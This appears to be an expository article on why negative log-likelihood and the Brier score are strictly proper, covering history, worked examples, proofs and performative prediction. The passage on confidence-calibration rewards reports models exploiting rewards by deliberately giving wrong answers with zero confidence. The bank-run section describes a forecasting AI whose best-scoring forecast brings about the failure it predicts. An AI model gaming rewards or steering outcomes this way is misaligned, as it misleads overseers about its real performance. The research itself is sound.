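# Why negative log-likelihood and squared error recover the true conditional distribution

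## Labels, losses and the distribution behind them

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a list of symptoms, and returns a probability for each of several classes. A language model is a classifier whose input is the text so far and whose classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next. Developers train these models on examples with known answers. They choose a loss, a function that turns a prediction and an answer into a penalty, and adjust the model until the average penalty over the examples is small. The usual loss is negative log-likelihood (NLL), and squared error is also common.

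Much of current AI depends on this procedure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), attributes the abilities of modern systems mostly to one simple process, training a predictor on a very large corpus. He proposes that developers compare their models by cross-entropy, which is average NLL. OpenAI's measurements, published with the essay, show how well successive models predict the next token of code kept out of the training data, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

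The training examples contain no probabilities. A medical record lists a patient as ill or healthy, and a text has exactly one next token at each position. People still read a trained system's outputs as probabilities, and for NLL and squared error a theorem supports this. Of all possible outputs, the true probabilities of the classes given the input have the lowest average penalty in the long run. One might instead expect the penalty to push the outputs towards 0 and 1, since every label is a 0 or a 1.

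Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993) give a simple example in *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*. Of 100 patients with the same symptom, 90 have the disease (label 1) and 10 do not (label 0). A model that receives only the symptom has to output the same number for all of them. An output of 1 is exactly right for 90 patients and as wrong as possible for the other 10, while 0.9 is not exactly right for any patient. To find which number training should produce, we need to write out the losses.

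### Forecasts, labels and penalties

A distribution over a finite set of classes is a list of non-negative numbers, one per class, that add up to 1. The true distribution, p, gives the probability with which each class occurs, and the forecast, q, is the distribution that a model or a person predicts. Usually the probabilities depend on an input x. The true conditional distribution, p(y|x), is the probability of each label y given x in the process that generated the data. For the patients, x is the symptom, and p(y|x) consists of the probability of illness and the probability of health among people with that symptom.

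The label Y is the class that occurred. The one-hot label e_Y gives the same information as a vector, with 1 in the position of that class and 0 everywhere else. With three classes, the one-hot label for the second is (0, 1, 0), which records only that the second class occurred this time. Much of the puzzlement probably arises because the entries add up to 1, so the label has the form of a distribution and can be misread as a claim that the second class had probability 1.

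A scoring rule is a function that gives a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. (The word "loss" means the same thing when the function serves as a training objective.) For a forecast q and an outcome y, with e for the one-hot label of y, the two rules are:

NLL(q, y) = −ln q(y)

Brier(q, y) = (q₁ − e₁)² + (q₂ − e₂)² + … , with one term for each class

NLL, also called the logarithmic score, depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the class that occurred. It is 0 if that probability was 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The Brier score, which is squared error on one-hot labels, depends on every entry of the forecast and lies between 0 and 2. Suppose the forecast is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the first class occurs. The NLL is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. The Brier score is (1 − 0.5)² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

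With two classes, most authors shorten the Brier score to (q − y)², where q is the probability of the class coded 1 and y is 0 or 1. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) do this in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. The short form is exactly half the sum over both classes. The factor of two doesn't change which forecast is best, but it confuses people when they compare published scores.

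We learn little about a forecast from its penalty on one outcome, so we average penalties, in one of two ways. The average loss on data is the sum of the penalties over the training examples divided by their number. The expected loss is the average penalty under the true distribution, found by multiplying the penalty for each possible outcome by that outcome's true probability and adding up the results. The theorem is about the expected loss, but developers can compute only the average loss, so training lowers that instead. As the number of independent examples grows, the average loss of any fixed forecast approaches its expected loss.

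### What the hundred patients show

Let v be the model's single output, its probability of illness. Ninety patients have label 1 and ten have label 0, so the average squared error over the file is 0.9(1 − v)² + 0.1v², and the average NLL is −0.9 ln v − 0.1 ln(1 − v). The table gives both for several values of v. The last column shows a third loss, the fourth power of the gap between output and label, which Miller and colleagues say behaves differently.

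| Output v | Average squared error | Average NLL | Average fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.6931 | 0.0625 |
| 0.70 | 0.1300 | 0.4414 | 0.0313 |
| 0.80 | 0.1000 | 0.3618 | 0.0424 |
| 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.3251 | 0.0657 |
| 0.95 | 0.0925 | 0.3457 | 0.0815 |
| 1.00 | 0.1000 | infinite | 0.1000 |

Squared error and NLL are both lowest at an output of 0.9, the share of ill patients in the file. An output of 1 raises the average squared error only slightly, but it makes the average NLL infinite because it gives probability 0 to the actual condition of the ten healthy patients.

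If misses are penalised by their fourth power instead, the average loss is lowest at an output of about 0.675. This loss penalises large misses so heavily that the ten healthy patients pull the output down much further than their number warrants. A loss that grows with the distance from the label therefore doesn't always recover the probability. Squared error and NLL do, because their expected loss is lowest at the true distribution and nowhere else. Miller and colleagues call this property "P-admissibility" and work out which losses have it; in statistics, a scoring rule with this property is usually called strictly proper.

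The 0.9 is a frequency in a file of 100 records. Among everyone with the symptom, the probability of illness may well be 0.87 or 0.93, and no loss can determine the exact value from these records. Miller and colleagues deliberately set this sampling error aside and use "probability" to mean the relative frequency in the training set.

### Three classes

With two classes, one number fixes the whole forecast, so an example with three classes shows more. Let the true distribution over dry weather, rain and snow on a winter day be p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and let a forecaster announce q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The forecaster ranks the classes correctly but gives dry weather too little probability. The next table compares q with the forecast p.

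| Class that occurs | True probability | NLL of p | NLL of q | Brier score of p | Brier score of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.693 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Second | 0.2 | 1.609 | 1.204 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Third | 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.609 | 1.34 | 0.98 |
| Expected loss | | 0.802 | 0.887 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

On three days in ten, the second or third class occurs and the wrong forecast gets the smaller penalty under both rules. The true distribution has the lower average penalty only when the outcomes are weighted by their true probabilities, and the margin is modest: 0.085 for NLL and 0.06 for the Brier score. The penalties also vary so much between outcomes that, for NLL, it takes roughly 85 independent outcomes before the expected gap between the two averages is twice its standard error. A single label is therefore very weak evidence about which forecast is right, so the proofs have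 to be about expectations.

### From weather forecasts to neural networks

The theory began with the weather. Forecasters in Western Australia started to attach rough probabilities to their forecasts in 1905, according to a set of lecture notes on convex analysis, Border, in *Convexity and incentive design*, and an American meteorologist objected at the time that the public wanted plain statements. Once forecasts carry probabilities, somebody has to mark them. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, writing at the US Weather Bureau, worried that a forecaster who knows the marking scheme will play to it and announce something other than what he expects. Brier's remedy was the sum of squares above, which he averaged over all occasions. He tried it on ten actual rain forecasts, which scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster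 with no skill who said "0.3" every time would have scored 0.42. Saying "0.2" every time gives 0.44. (Declaring dry weather with certainty every time, the most frequent outcome, would have cost 0.6.)

Brier is often credited with the theorem for squared error. In the 1950 paper, Brier calls it easy to show that, among forecasts that stay the same on every occasion, the best one equals the observed relative frequencies, and gives the minimum score as 1 minus the sum of their squares. Replacing the frequencies with probabilities gives the general theorem, so most of the mathematics is there, but Brier did not write out that step or prove either version. Brier then argues in words that the score encourages a forecaster to state unbiased estimates of the probabilities, and closes by asking for further study. Waghmare and Ziegel write that Brier showed the score to have this effect, while Border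 finds the argument hard to follow.

The record is clearer for the logarithm. I. J. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), based on a 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, proposes a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and notes a connection with information theory. Border credits Good with the proof that the logarithmic score is strictly proper. John McCarthy gave the general definition of a proper score in 1956, and Waghmare and Ziegel consider him the first to state it clearly. In a letter to Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described someone paying a weatherman according to the probabilities he announced and the weather that followed, under a rule that must give him a reason to report the probabilities he really holds. McCarthy had also described all the rules that do this, though Border notes that he gave no proof. He recalled in the letter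 that a colleague, Gleason, had found an error affecting the case of only two kinds of weather, which McCarthy never fully understood. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalised the description using convex analysis, and Border refers readers to it for a full proof.

Neural-network researchers reached the same result from another direction. Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, trace the two-class version for squared error to a 1973 book by Duda and Hart, then list several papers from 1988 onwards, including Baum and Wilczek on cross-entropy and Bourlard and Wellekens on squared error. They also contribute short proofs for any number of classes, using labels that they call "1 of M" and that people now call one-hot. They wrote because many practitioners thought outputs should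 be near 0 or 1 and took anything in between as a sign that the network needed more training. Richard and Lippmann replied that such outputs may simply mean that the classes overlap, so the same input can go with either label. In the file of 100 patients, for example, the right output is 0.9, and more training would not change that.

The two traditions seem to have had little contact. The 1993 paper by Miller and colleagues cites six works, all on neural networks and published from 1988 to 1990, and does not mention Brier, Good or McCarthy. For yes-or-no labels, its condition for a loss to recover probabilities overlaps with a theorem that Hendrickson and Buehler published 22 years earlier.

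## What makes a scoring rule proper

In the examples so far, the true distribution beat one or two rival forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast can beat the true distribution on average, whatever that distribution is. To write this as an inequality, let S(q, y) be the penalty for forecast q when class y occurs, and let S(q, p) be the expected loss of q when outcomes come from p:

S(q, p) = p(1) S(q, 1) + p(2) S(q, 2) + … , with one term for each class

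The forecast comes first and the true distribution second. The rule S is proper if

S(p, p) ≤ S(q, p) for every p and every q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p. For the winter day with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), NLL gave 0.802 on the left and 0.887 on the right.

The words "for every p" matter as much as the inequality. The fourth-power loss, which pulled the patients' 0.9 down to 0.675, recovers an even chance exactly, so it would pass a test on a fair coin. Nobody knows the true distribution before training, so a useful rule has to work for all of them. (Some rules are proper for one set of distributions and not beyond it, which is why Waghmare and Ziegel stress that the set has to be clear. Here it contains every distribution over a finite number of classes.)

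Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. Some authors still write "proper" where others write "strictly proper".

### Signs, scales and added terms

Many papers reverse the inequality. Gneiting and Raftery treat the score as a reward that the forecaster wants to be large, so their logarithmic score is ln q(y), without the minus sign, and the true distribution has the highest expected score. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, most newer work uses penalties, which the forecaster wants to be small. Some papers also put the outcome before the forecast. These conventions are mathematically equivalent, but a reader who misses the sign will rank forecasts backwards.

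Two rules can also look different and amount to the same thing. Multiply a rule S by a positive constant a, and add any function b(y) of the outcome. The expected loss becomes

a S(q, p) + p(1) b(1) + p(2) b(2) + …

and the forecast q appears only in the first term. So the best forecast stays where it was, and all the others keep their order. It therefore makes no difference whether a developer reports NLL in natural units or in bits (bits are natural units divided by ln 2). The "quadratic score" in part of the literature, 2q(y) minus the sum of the squared forecast probabilities, is just 1 minus the Brier score.

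The multiplier does have to be the same for every outcome. Suppose only ten of the hundred patients are healthy, and a developer counts each of them nine times to make up for their small number. Each group then has a total weight of 90, so both NLL and squared error are lowest at an output of 0.5 instead of 0.9. In general, if the penalty for class y is multiplied by w(y), a strictly proper rule recovers a distribution proportional to p(y)w(y).

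A subtler version of this problem arises with the skill scores that meteorologists like to report. A skill score is the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, such as the historical average, divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would have achieved. The divisor depends on the weather that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier score, the gain from misstating one's beliefs shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

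### Rules that fail

A rule that gives every forecast the same penalty satisfies the inequality, so propriety without "strictly" guarantees very little. Accuracy is an example used in practice. Its penalty is 0 if the class with the highest forecast probability occurs and 1 otherwise. On the winter day, the honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.3, the lowest possible, because no class has a probability above 0.7. Accuracy is therefore proper. But (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (1, 0, 0) and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) also have an expected penalty of 0.3, so the expected penalty doesn't identify the true distribution.

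Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that, with two classes, the misclassification penalty for a given outcome depends only on whether the forecast lies above or below one half. Among the systems they compare for forecasting solar flares a day ahead, one from Korea and one from Trinity College Dublin had almost the same misclassification rate, 0.273 and 0.275. The Dublin system's average logarithmic score was 0.587, while the Korean system's was infinite because at least once it gave probability 0 to the outcome that occurred.

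The linear penalty 1 − q(y), the probability a forecast placed on the classes that did not occur, isn't proper. Its expected value is 1 minus the sum of p(y)q(y) over the classes, so the honest winter forecast gets 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46. The forecast (1, 0, 0), which is certain of dry weather, gets 1 − 0.7 = 0.30. Moving probability from rain or snow to dry weather lowers the expected penalty at a constant rate, so the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast is certain of dry weather.

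Even a small exaggeration can lower the expected penalty under the linear rule. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, take an event with probability 0.6. The expected linear penalty is 0.48 for the honest forecast and 0.47 for a forecast of 0.65. Under squared error, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425. The linear rule still appeals to people, and Gneiting and Raftery mention a similar improper score that meteorologists proposed in 1999.

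Expanding the squares in the Brier score gives 1 − 2q(y) + (q₁² + q₂² + …), which is twice the linear penalty, plus the sum of the squared forecast probabilities, minus 1. The sum of squares is 1 for a forecast of certainty and 0.54 for the honest winter forecast. This difference reverses the linear penalty's ranking of the two forecasts, since the expected Brier score is 0.60 for (1, 0, 0) and 0.46 for the truth.

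Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, retells a 1951 observation by Brier and Allen that shows why squared error recovers a probability and absolute error does not. A forecaster who must give a temperature as a single number should report the most probable temperature if the employer counts exact hits, the median if the employer averages the absolute errors, and the mean if the employer averages the squared errors. For a label that is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the most probable value and the median are both 1, but the mean is 0.9.

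Higher powers miss in the opposite direction. With two classes, let p be the probability of label 1 and q the output, and let the penalty be the gap between output and label raised to the power n. The expected penalty is p(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − p)qⁿ. For n above 1, its slope is zero where p(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − p)qⁿ⁻¹, and rearranging gives

(1 − q)/q = ((1 − p)/p)^(1/(n−1))

The left side is the odds against label 1 according to the output, and the right side is the true odds against it, raised to a power. The two agree for every p only if that power is 1, which means n = 2. For the patients, the true odds against illness are 1/9. With n = 4, the right side is the cube root of 1/9, about 0.481, so q is 1/1.481, or about 0.675, as in the earlier table.

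| Exponent n | Best output when p = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.988 |
| 1.99 | 0.902 |
| 2 | 0.900 |
| 2.01 | 0.898 |
| 3 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.675 |
| 10 | 0.561 |

Exponents above 2 pull the output towards one half, and exponents between 1 and 2 push it towards certainty. For exponents of 1 or below, the best output is 1. NLL doesn't belong to this family, so it needs a separate proof that it is proper.

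### Honest reports and recovered distributions

The p in the inequality can represent a person's belief or the process that produces the data, and people draw different conclusions in each case.

Suppose p is a forecaster's belief. If she uses p to calculate the expected penalty for each possible announcement, she finds that announcing p gives the lowest. Brier and McCarthy were concerned with this setting, and the 0.24 and 0.2425 above come from it. The inequality guarantees that a forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty will announce her belief, but not that the belief is accurate. A forecaster who wrongly thinks that rain has a 5% chance does best, by her own calculation, to announce 5%. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, announcing her belief still minimizes her expected penalty, but other announcements often do equally well.

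Now suppose p is the distribution that generated the data, rather than someone's belief. To estimate p, we take a family of candidate distributions, compute each one's average penalty on the data and keep the one with the lowest. Gneiting and Raftery call this method optimum score estimation. With NLL as the rule, it is maximum likelihood, a standard method in statistics. By the inequality, no candidate has a lower expected penalty than p, and with enough data the average penalty is close to the expected one. The method needs a strictly proper rule, because under a merely proper one a false distribution can tie with the true one, as can happen with accuracy.

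Training a classifier is a form of estimation. According to the theorem, a network outputs 0.9 for a symptom because 90% of the patients with that symptom in the data are ill. The same would be true of a table of numbers that a clerk adjusted by hand to minimize the same loss. The theorem is therefore no evidence that the network has a private opinion and reports it honestly.

### The accuracy argument and Norton's objection

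Philosophers also use scoring rules to argue that degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, treats the score as a measure a third party could use to judge how good a set of beliefs is, and stresses that believers don't choose their beliefs to lower a penalty.

The argument rests on a theorem that Predd and colleagues prove. Under any strictly proper rule (with a mild continuity condition), every set of numbers that breaks the laws of probability has a lawful alternative with a lower penalty whatever happens, and no lawful set has such an alternative. For example, if event E cannot happen without event F, giving E 0.95 and F 0.55 breaks the laws of probability, but giving them 0.6 and 0.9 does not. The total squared error of the first pair is 0.205 if both events happen, 1.105 if only F does and 1.205 if neither does. The second pair's totals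 are lower in every case, at 0.17, 0.37 and 1.17. If a low penalty means accuracy, then caring about accuracy alone seems to be a reason to have beliefs that obey the laws of probability.

Norton objects that the choice of scoring rule alone determines whether the best beliefs are probabilities. He replaces the squares with nth powers and finds the best-scoring beliefs about several mutually exclusive outcomes. For more than two outcomes, these beliefs add up to 1 only when n is 2. With 28 outcomes and n = 4, for example, the best equal belief in each outcome is 1/4, for a total of 7. In Norton's view, anyone who admits only the rules that favour probabilities has assumed the conclusion.

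The mathematics is right, and the table of exponents shows the same sensitivity, but the result is narrower than it may sound. Norton's power rules use mirror-image penalties, (1 − q)ⁿ for an event that happens and qⁿ for one that doesn't, and the improper ones fail because the two penalties don't match. Norton shows that a rule can keep a power such as q⁴ for the event that doesn't happen and still be strictly proper if the other penalty is changed to match. For q⁴, the matching penalty is q⁴ − (4/3)q³ plus a constant.

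Norton reports that Joyce also defends strict propriety on independent grounds. Suppose your beliefs are p, and your measure of accuracy gives some other q a lower expected penalty, calculated with p. You would then have to regard q as more accurate than your own beliefs, which reasonable beliefs shouldn't require. Some probabilistic beliefs are plainly reasonable, such as 1/6 for each face of a fair die, so an acceptable measure of accuracy shouldn't rule them out in advance. Together, these two demands lead to strictly proper rules. Norton objects that this gives probabilities a protected status that no other kind of belief can then share. The defence should satisfy anyone who already thinks known chances should determine one's confidence, but it gives a thoroughgoing sceptic about probabilities little reason to change their mind.

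The dispute does not affect the theorem about training. In training, the labels come from a distribution, so p is a probability from the start. Norton himself calls the use of strictly proper rules in such settings benign.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

The inequality holds p fixed while q varies, which assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, in a passage that Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. The assumption is safe for a classifier that learns from old medical records or a language model that learns from finished text, because the labels exist before the model outputs anything.

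It fails for many public forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a bank, while readers decide from the forecast whether to withdraw their money. In their example, a published probability v leads to a run with probability

v − 1.5(v − 0.1)(v − 0.6)(v − 0.9)

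The forecast equals the resulting probability of a run at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts would be accurate once published. Under squared error, (v − y)², their expected penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecast of 1 leads to a run with probability 0.946 and has a lower expected penalty, 0.054. The best-scoring forecast is therefore inaccurate, and it makes the bank very likely to fail.

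Part of every expected penalty comes from the unpredictability of the outcome. A forecaster normally can't change that part, but one who can influence the outcome can lower it by making the outcome more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where only one forecast is accurate but another scores better. In their simulations with the quadratic score, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10%. For two outcomes and limited influence, they construct rules whose best-scoring forecast is as close to accurate as desired, and they show that this is impossible for three or more outcomes.

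One remedy is to forecast separately for each possible reaction. A health agency could announce how many infections to expect if the government imposes distancing and how many if it doesn't, and neither figure would depend on the announcement. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper rules can still fail. Only one of the two scenarios happens, and the announcement may influence which, so the forecaster can gain by steering events towards the scenario that is easier to predict. They propose scoring the forecast by an unbiased estimate of its distance from the distribution that the forecast brought about.

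### A model that picks its own answer

Influence over the outcome also arises in the training of language models, when a model answers a question and states its confidence in the answer. The event to forecast is "this answer is correct", and the model produced the answer. Developers usually train such models by reinforcement learning: the model generates answers, and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term for the stated confidence c. (These are rewards, so higher is better.)

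reward = 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is correct, and −c² if it is wrong

Let s be the chance that the answer is correct. The 1 for correctness depends only on the outcome, so by the argument about added terms it can't change the best confidence for a given answer, which is c = s. But the model can also choose a different answer, and the added term affects that choice. With c = s, the expected reward is s − s(1 − s)² − (1 − s)s² = s². This rises with s, so the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating that answer's actual chance of being correct as its confidence.

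If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier term, giving ln c for a correct answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, honest confidence (c = s) is still optimal for each answer. The expected reward is then s + s ln s + (1 − s) ln(1 − s), which is s minus the entropy of an event with probability s, the lowest expected NLL possible for that event.

| Chance s that the answer is correct | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus log | Brier alone |
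|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the log column, deliberately giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with confidence 0, earns 0. An honest attempt with an even chance of success loses 0.19 on average, and an attempt scores higher than the deliberate mistake only when its chance of success is above about 0.65. In the last column, correctness earns no reward, so the deliberate mistake scores at least as well as every honest attempt.

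Damani and colleagues work out how large the reward for correctness has to be. When s rises slightly, the expected reward changes in proportion to the reward for correctness minus a gap. The gap is the penalty for a correct answer minus the penalty for a wrong one, both at confidence s. Under the Brier score the gap is (1 − s)² − s² = 1 − 2s, which never exceeds 1, so a reward of 1 is enough. Under the logarithmic score the gap is ln((1 − s)/s), which grows without limit as s approaches 0, so no finite reward is enough.

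*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to schemes in which the reward for correctness varies with confidence. For a proper scheme, the only remaining test is whether a correct answer given with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer given with almost no confidence. A Brier term with weight k passes only if k is at most 1. The logarithmic version fails because it gives an infinite penalty to a correct answer at confidence 0. A scheme can still give an infinite penalty to a confident mistake and pass, as does the paper's scheme that gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

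Damani and colleagues tried the Brier version on a language model with about seven billion parameters, using questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The model answered 62.1% of them correctly, nearly matching the 63.0% for a model trained only on correctness. The average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers fell from 0.37 to 0.03. They also tested rewards that leave room for deliberate mistakes but, according to Tan and colleagues, found no concrete evidence that a model exploited them while learning accuracy and confidence together. Tan and colleagues did find the exploit under such rewards, on some questions in ordinary datasets, while schemes that pass their test resisted it.

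## Negative log-likelihood and Gibbs' inequality

NLL gave the right answer for the hundred patients and for the winter day, but no number of examples can show that it works for every true distribution. The proof takes a few lines. Its core is Gibbs' inequality: for any true distribution p and any forecast q over the same classes,

−Σ p(y) ln p(y) ≤ −Σ p(y) ln q(y)

with equality only when q = p. (Σ means the sum over all classes y.) The left side is the expected NLL of the true distribution and the right side is the expected NLL of the forecast, so this is the definition of a strictly proper rule, written out for NLL.

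### The proof

The proof uses the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, which holds for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. The difference t − 1 − ln t has slope 1 − 1/t, which is negative for t < 1 and positive for t > 1. The difference therefore has its only minimum at t = 1, where it equals 0.

Suppose first that p and q both give every class a positive probability. Put t = q(y)/p(y) and multiply both sides by p(y):

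p(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)) ≤ q(y) − p(y)

When we add these inequalities over all classes, the right sides sum to 1 − 1 = 0, so the sum of p(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)) is at most 0. Since ln(q(y)/p(y)) = ln q(y) − ln p(y), this rearranges into Gibbs' inequality.

The table applies the steps to the winter day, with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The signs are reversed, so each entry in the second column must be at least as large as the entry beside it in the third.

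| Class | p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)) | p(y) − q(y) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.2355 | 0.2 | 0.0355 |
| Rain | −0.0811 | −0.1 | 0.0189 |
| Snow | −0.0693 | −0.1 | 0.0307 |
| Total | 0.0851 | 0 | 0.0851 |

The forecast q has a lower loss than the true distribution on rain and snow, so two entries in the second column are negative. These gains are too small to make up for its higher loss on dry weather.

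A class with p(y) = 0 never occurs, so it adds nothing to either expected loss and we can drop it from the sums. The remaining true probabilities still add up to 1, but the remaining forecast probabilities may add up to less, because the forecast may assign positive probability to the dropped class. The right sides then add up to 0 or less, so the inequality still holds. *Gibbs' inequality* (Soch, 2020) gives the proof in this form.

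If instead q(y) = 0 for a class that can occur, the forecast's expected NLL is infinite, and the inequality holds because the left side is finite. This penalty can look harsh by other standards. Ivanov points out in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that a language model that never outputs the letter Z would have an infinite loss, however capable it was otherwise.

The two sides are equal only if the inequality for each class that can occur is an equality, which happens only if q(y) = p(y). These probabilities add up to 1, so q must assign probability 0 to the impossible classes, and q = p for every class.

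### Jensen's inequality

A second proof rests on the shape of the logarithm, whose graph bends downwards everywhere. For such a function, which mathematicians call concave, the average of its values is never more than its value at the average. This is Jensen's inequality. Apply it to the ratios q(y)/p(y), with the true probabilities as weights and the sums running over the classes that can occur:

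Σ p(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)) ≤ ln( Σ p(y) · q(y)/p(y) ) = ln( Σ q(y) ) ≤ ln 1 = 0

On the winter day the ratios are about 0.71, 1.5 and 2. Their weighted average is exactly 1, so its logarithm is 0, while the weighted average of their logarithms is −0.085. Because the logarithm curves everywhere, the average of the logarithms equals the logarithm of the average only if all the ratios are the same. Equality throughout also requires the ratios to average 1, so each must be 1.

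The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Log probability is strictly proper scoring rule* uses Jensen's inequality for continuous outcomes, but its closing argument for uniqueness is faulty. It rules out any forecast that exceeds p somewhere, on the grounds that this would violate Jensen's inequality. But every forecast other than p exceeds p somewhere, as q does for rain (0.3 against 0.2), and Jensen's inequality still holds.

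### Lagrange multipliers and convexity

Both proofs so far start from the answer and confirm it. Calculus can find the answer. The task is to minimise the expected NLL over forecasts that add up to 1, and Lagrange's method handles such a condition by adding it to the function with an unknown multiplier λ:

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) + λ(Σ q(y) − 1)

The slope with respect to q(y) is −p(y)/q(y) + λ, which is zero when q(y) = p(y)/λ. Since p and q both sum to 1, λ = 1 and so q = p.

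This shows only that the expected loss is stationary at the truth, meaning that its slope there is zero in every permitted direction. A stationary point can also be a maximum. For example, reversing the sign of NLL gives the penalty ln q(y). Every slope changes sign, so the honest forecast is still the only stationary point, but it now has the highest expected penalty of any forecast. A forecaster can make the expected penalty as low as she likes by moving towards certainty.

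NLL is convex in q, meaning that its graph never bends downwards along any straight line, so any stationary point is a global minimum. The second derivative of −p(y) ln q(y) with respect to q(y) is p(y)/q(y)², which is positive, and each term contains only its own q(y). The sum therefore bends upwards in every direction, including those that keep the total probability at 1, so the minimum is unique.

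The Lagrange proof in The Book of Statistical Proofs writes the last probability as 1 minus the others, then checks only the second derivative in each remaining probability separately. In general, this isn't enough to establish a minimum. For example, x² + y² + 3xy curves upwards along both axes, but it equals −x² along the line y = −x, so its stationary point at the origin is not a minimum. The proof's conclusion is still correct for NLL because the curvature in any direction is a sum of squares with positive weights.

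The Lagrange calculation doesn't handle classes with p(y) = 0, because the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to q(y) is then λ, which is never zero. The best value for these classes is on the boundary, at q(y) = 0. The first proof covers them without a separate argument.

### Why the forecast must add up to 1

All three proofs use the condition on the total, and the result fails without it. Unlike almost every other strictly proper rule, NLL depends only on the probability given to the class that occurred, so it does not penalize large numbers for the other classes. A model that could output any three numbers between 0 and 1 would minimize its penalty by outputting (1, 1, 1). Its penalty would be 0 every day, while the true distribution has an expected penalty of 0.802. Under the condition, giving more probability to dry weather leaves less for rain or snow.

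Neural networks usually meet the condition by construction. The last layer produces one unrestricted number per class, and a function called softmax raises e to each of these numbers and divides the results by their sum. The outputs are then positive and add up to 1. (Softmax never outputs exactly 0, so a network can approach a distribution with an impossible class but never quite reach it.)

Adding the sum of all the outputs to −ln q(y) as a penalty would also work. The expected loss is then the sum of q(y) − p(y) ln q(y) over the classes. Its slope in each output is 1 − p(y)/q(y), which is zero when q(y) = p(y), even if nothing forces the outputs to add up to 1. On the winter day, the true distribution has an expected loss of 1.802, compared with 3 for (1, 1, 1).

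### Entropy plus KL divergence

Since ln q(y) = ln p(y) − ln(p(y)/q(y)), the expected NLL splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

The left side is the cross-entropy. The first term on the right is the entropy of p, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the regret under NLL. For the winter day, 0.887 = 0.802 + 0.085. By Gibbs' inequality, the KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when q = p.

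Only the KL divergence depends on q. The entropy depends only on p, so no change to the model can lower it. It is 0 when the outcome is certain, 0.325 for a patient with the symptom and 0.693 for a fair coin. For K classes it is at most ln K, because a forecast that gives every class probability 1/K has a cross-entropy of ln K whatever p is, and the entropy never exceeds the cross-entropy.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If q were the truth and p the forecast, it would be 0.092 instead of 0.085. Training uses the version weighted by the true probabilities, because the data come from the true distribution.

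The split also explains why Pachocki treats a predictor and a compressor as equivalent. An ideal code represents an outcome with forecast probability q(y) by a string of −log₂ q(y) bits, so likely outcomes get short strings. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for instance, the strings 0, 10 and 11 have exactly these lengths. Recording many winter days with an ideal code built for the forecast q takes 1.280 bits per day on average. A code built for p takes 1.157, the minimum for any code. The difference of 0.123 bits per day is the KL divergence.

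### Gibbs, Shannon, Kullback and Leibler

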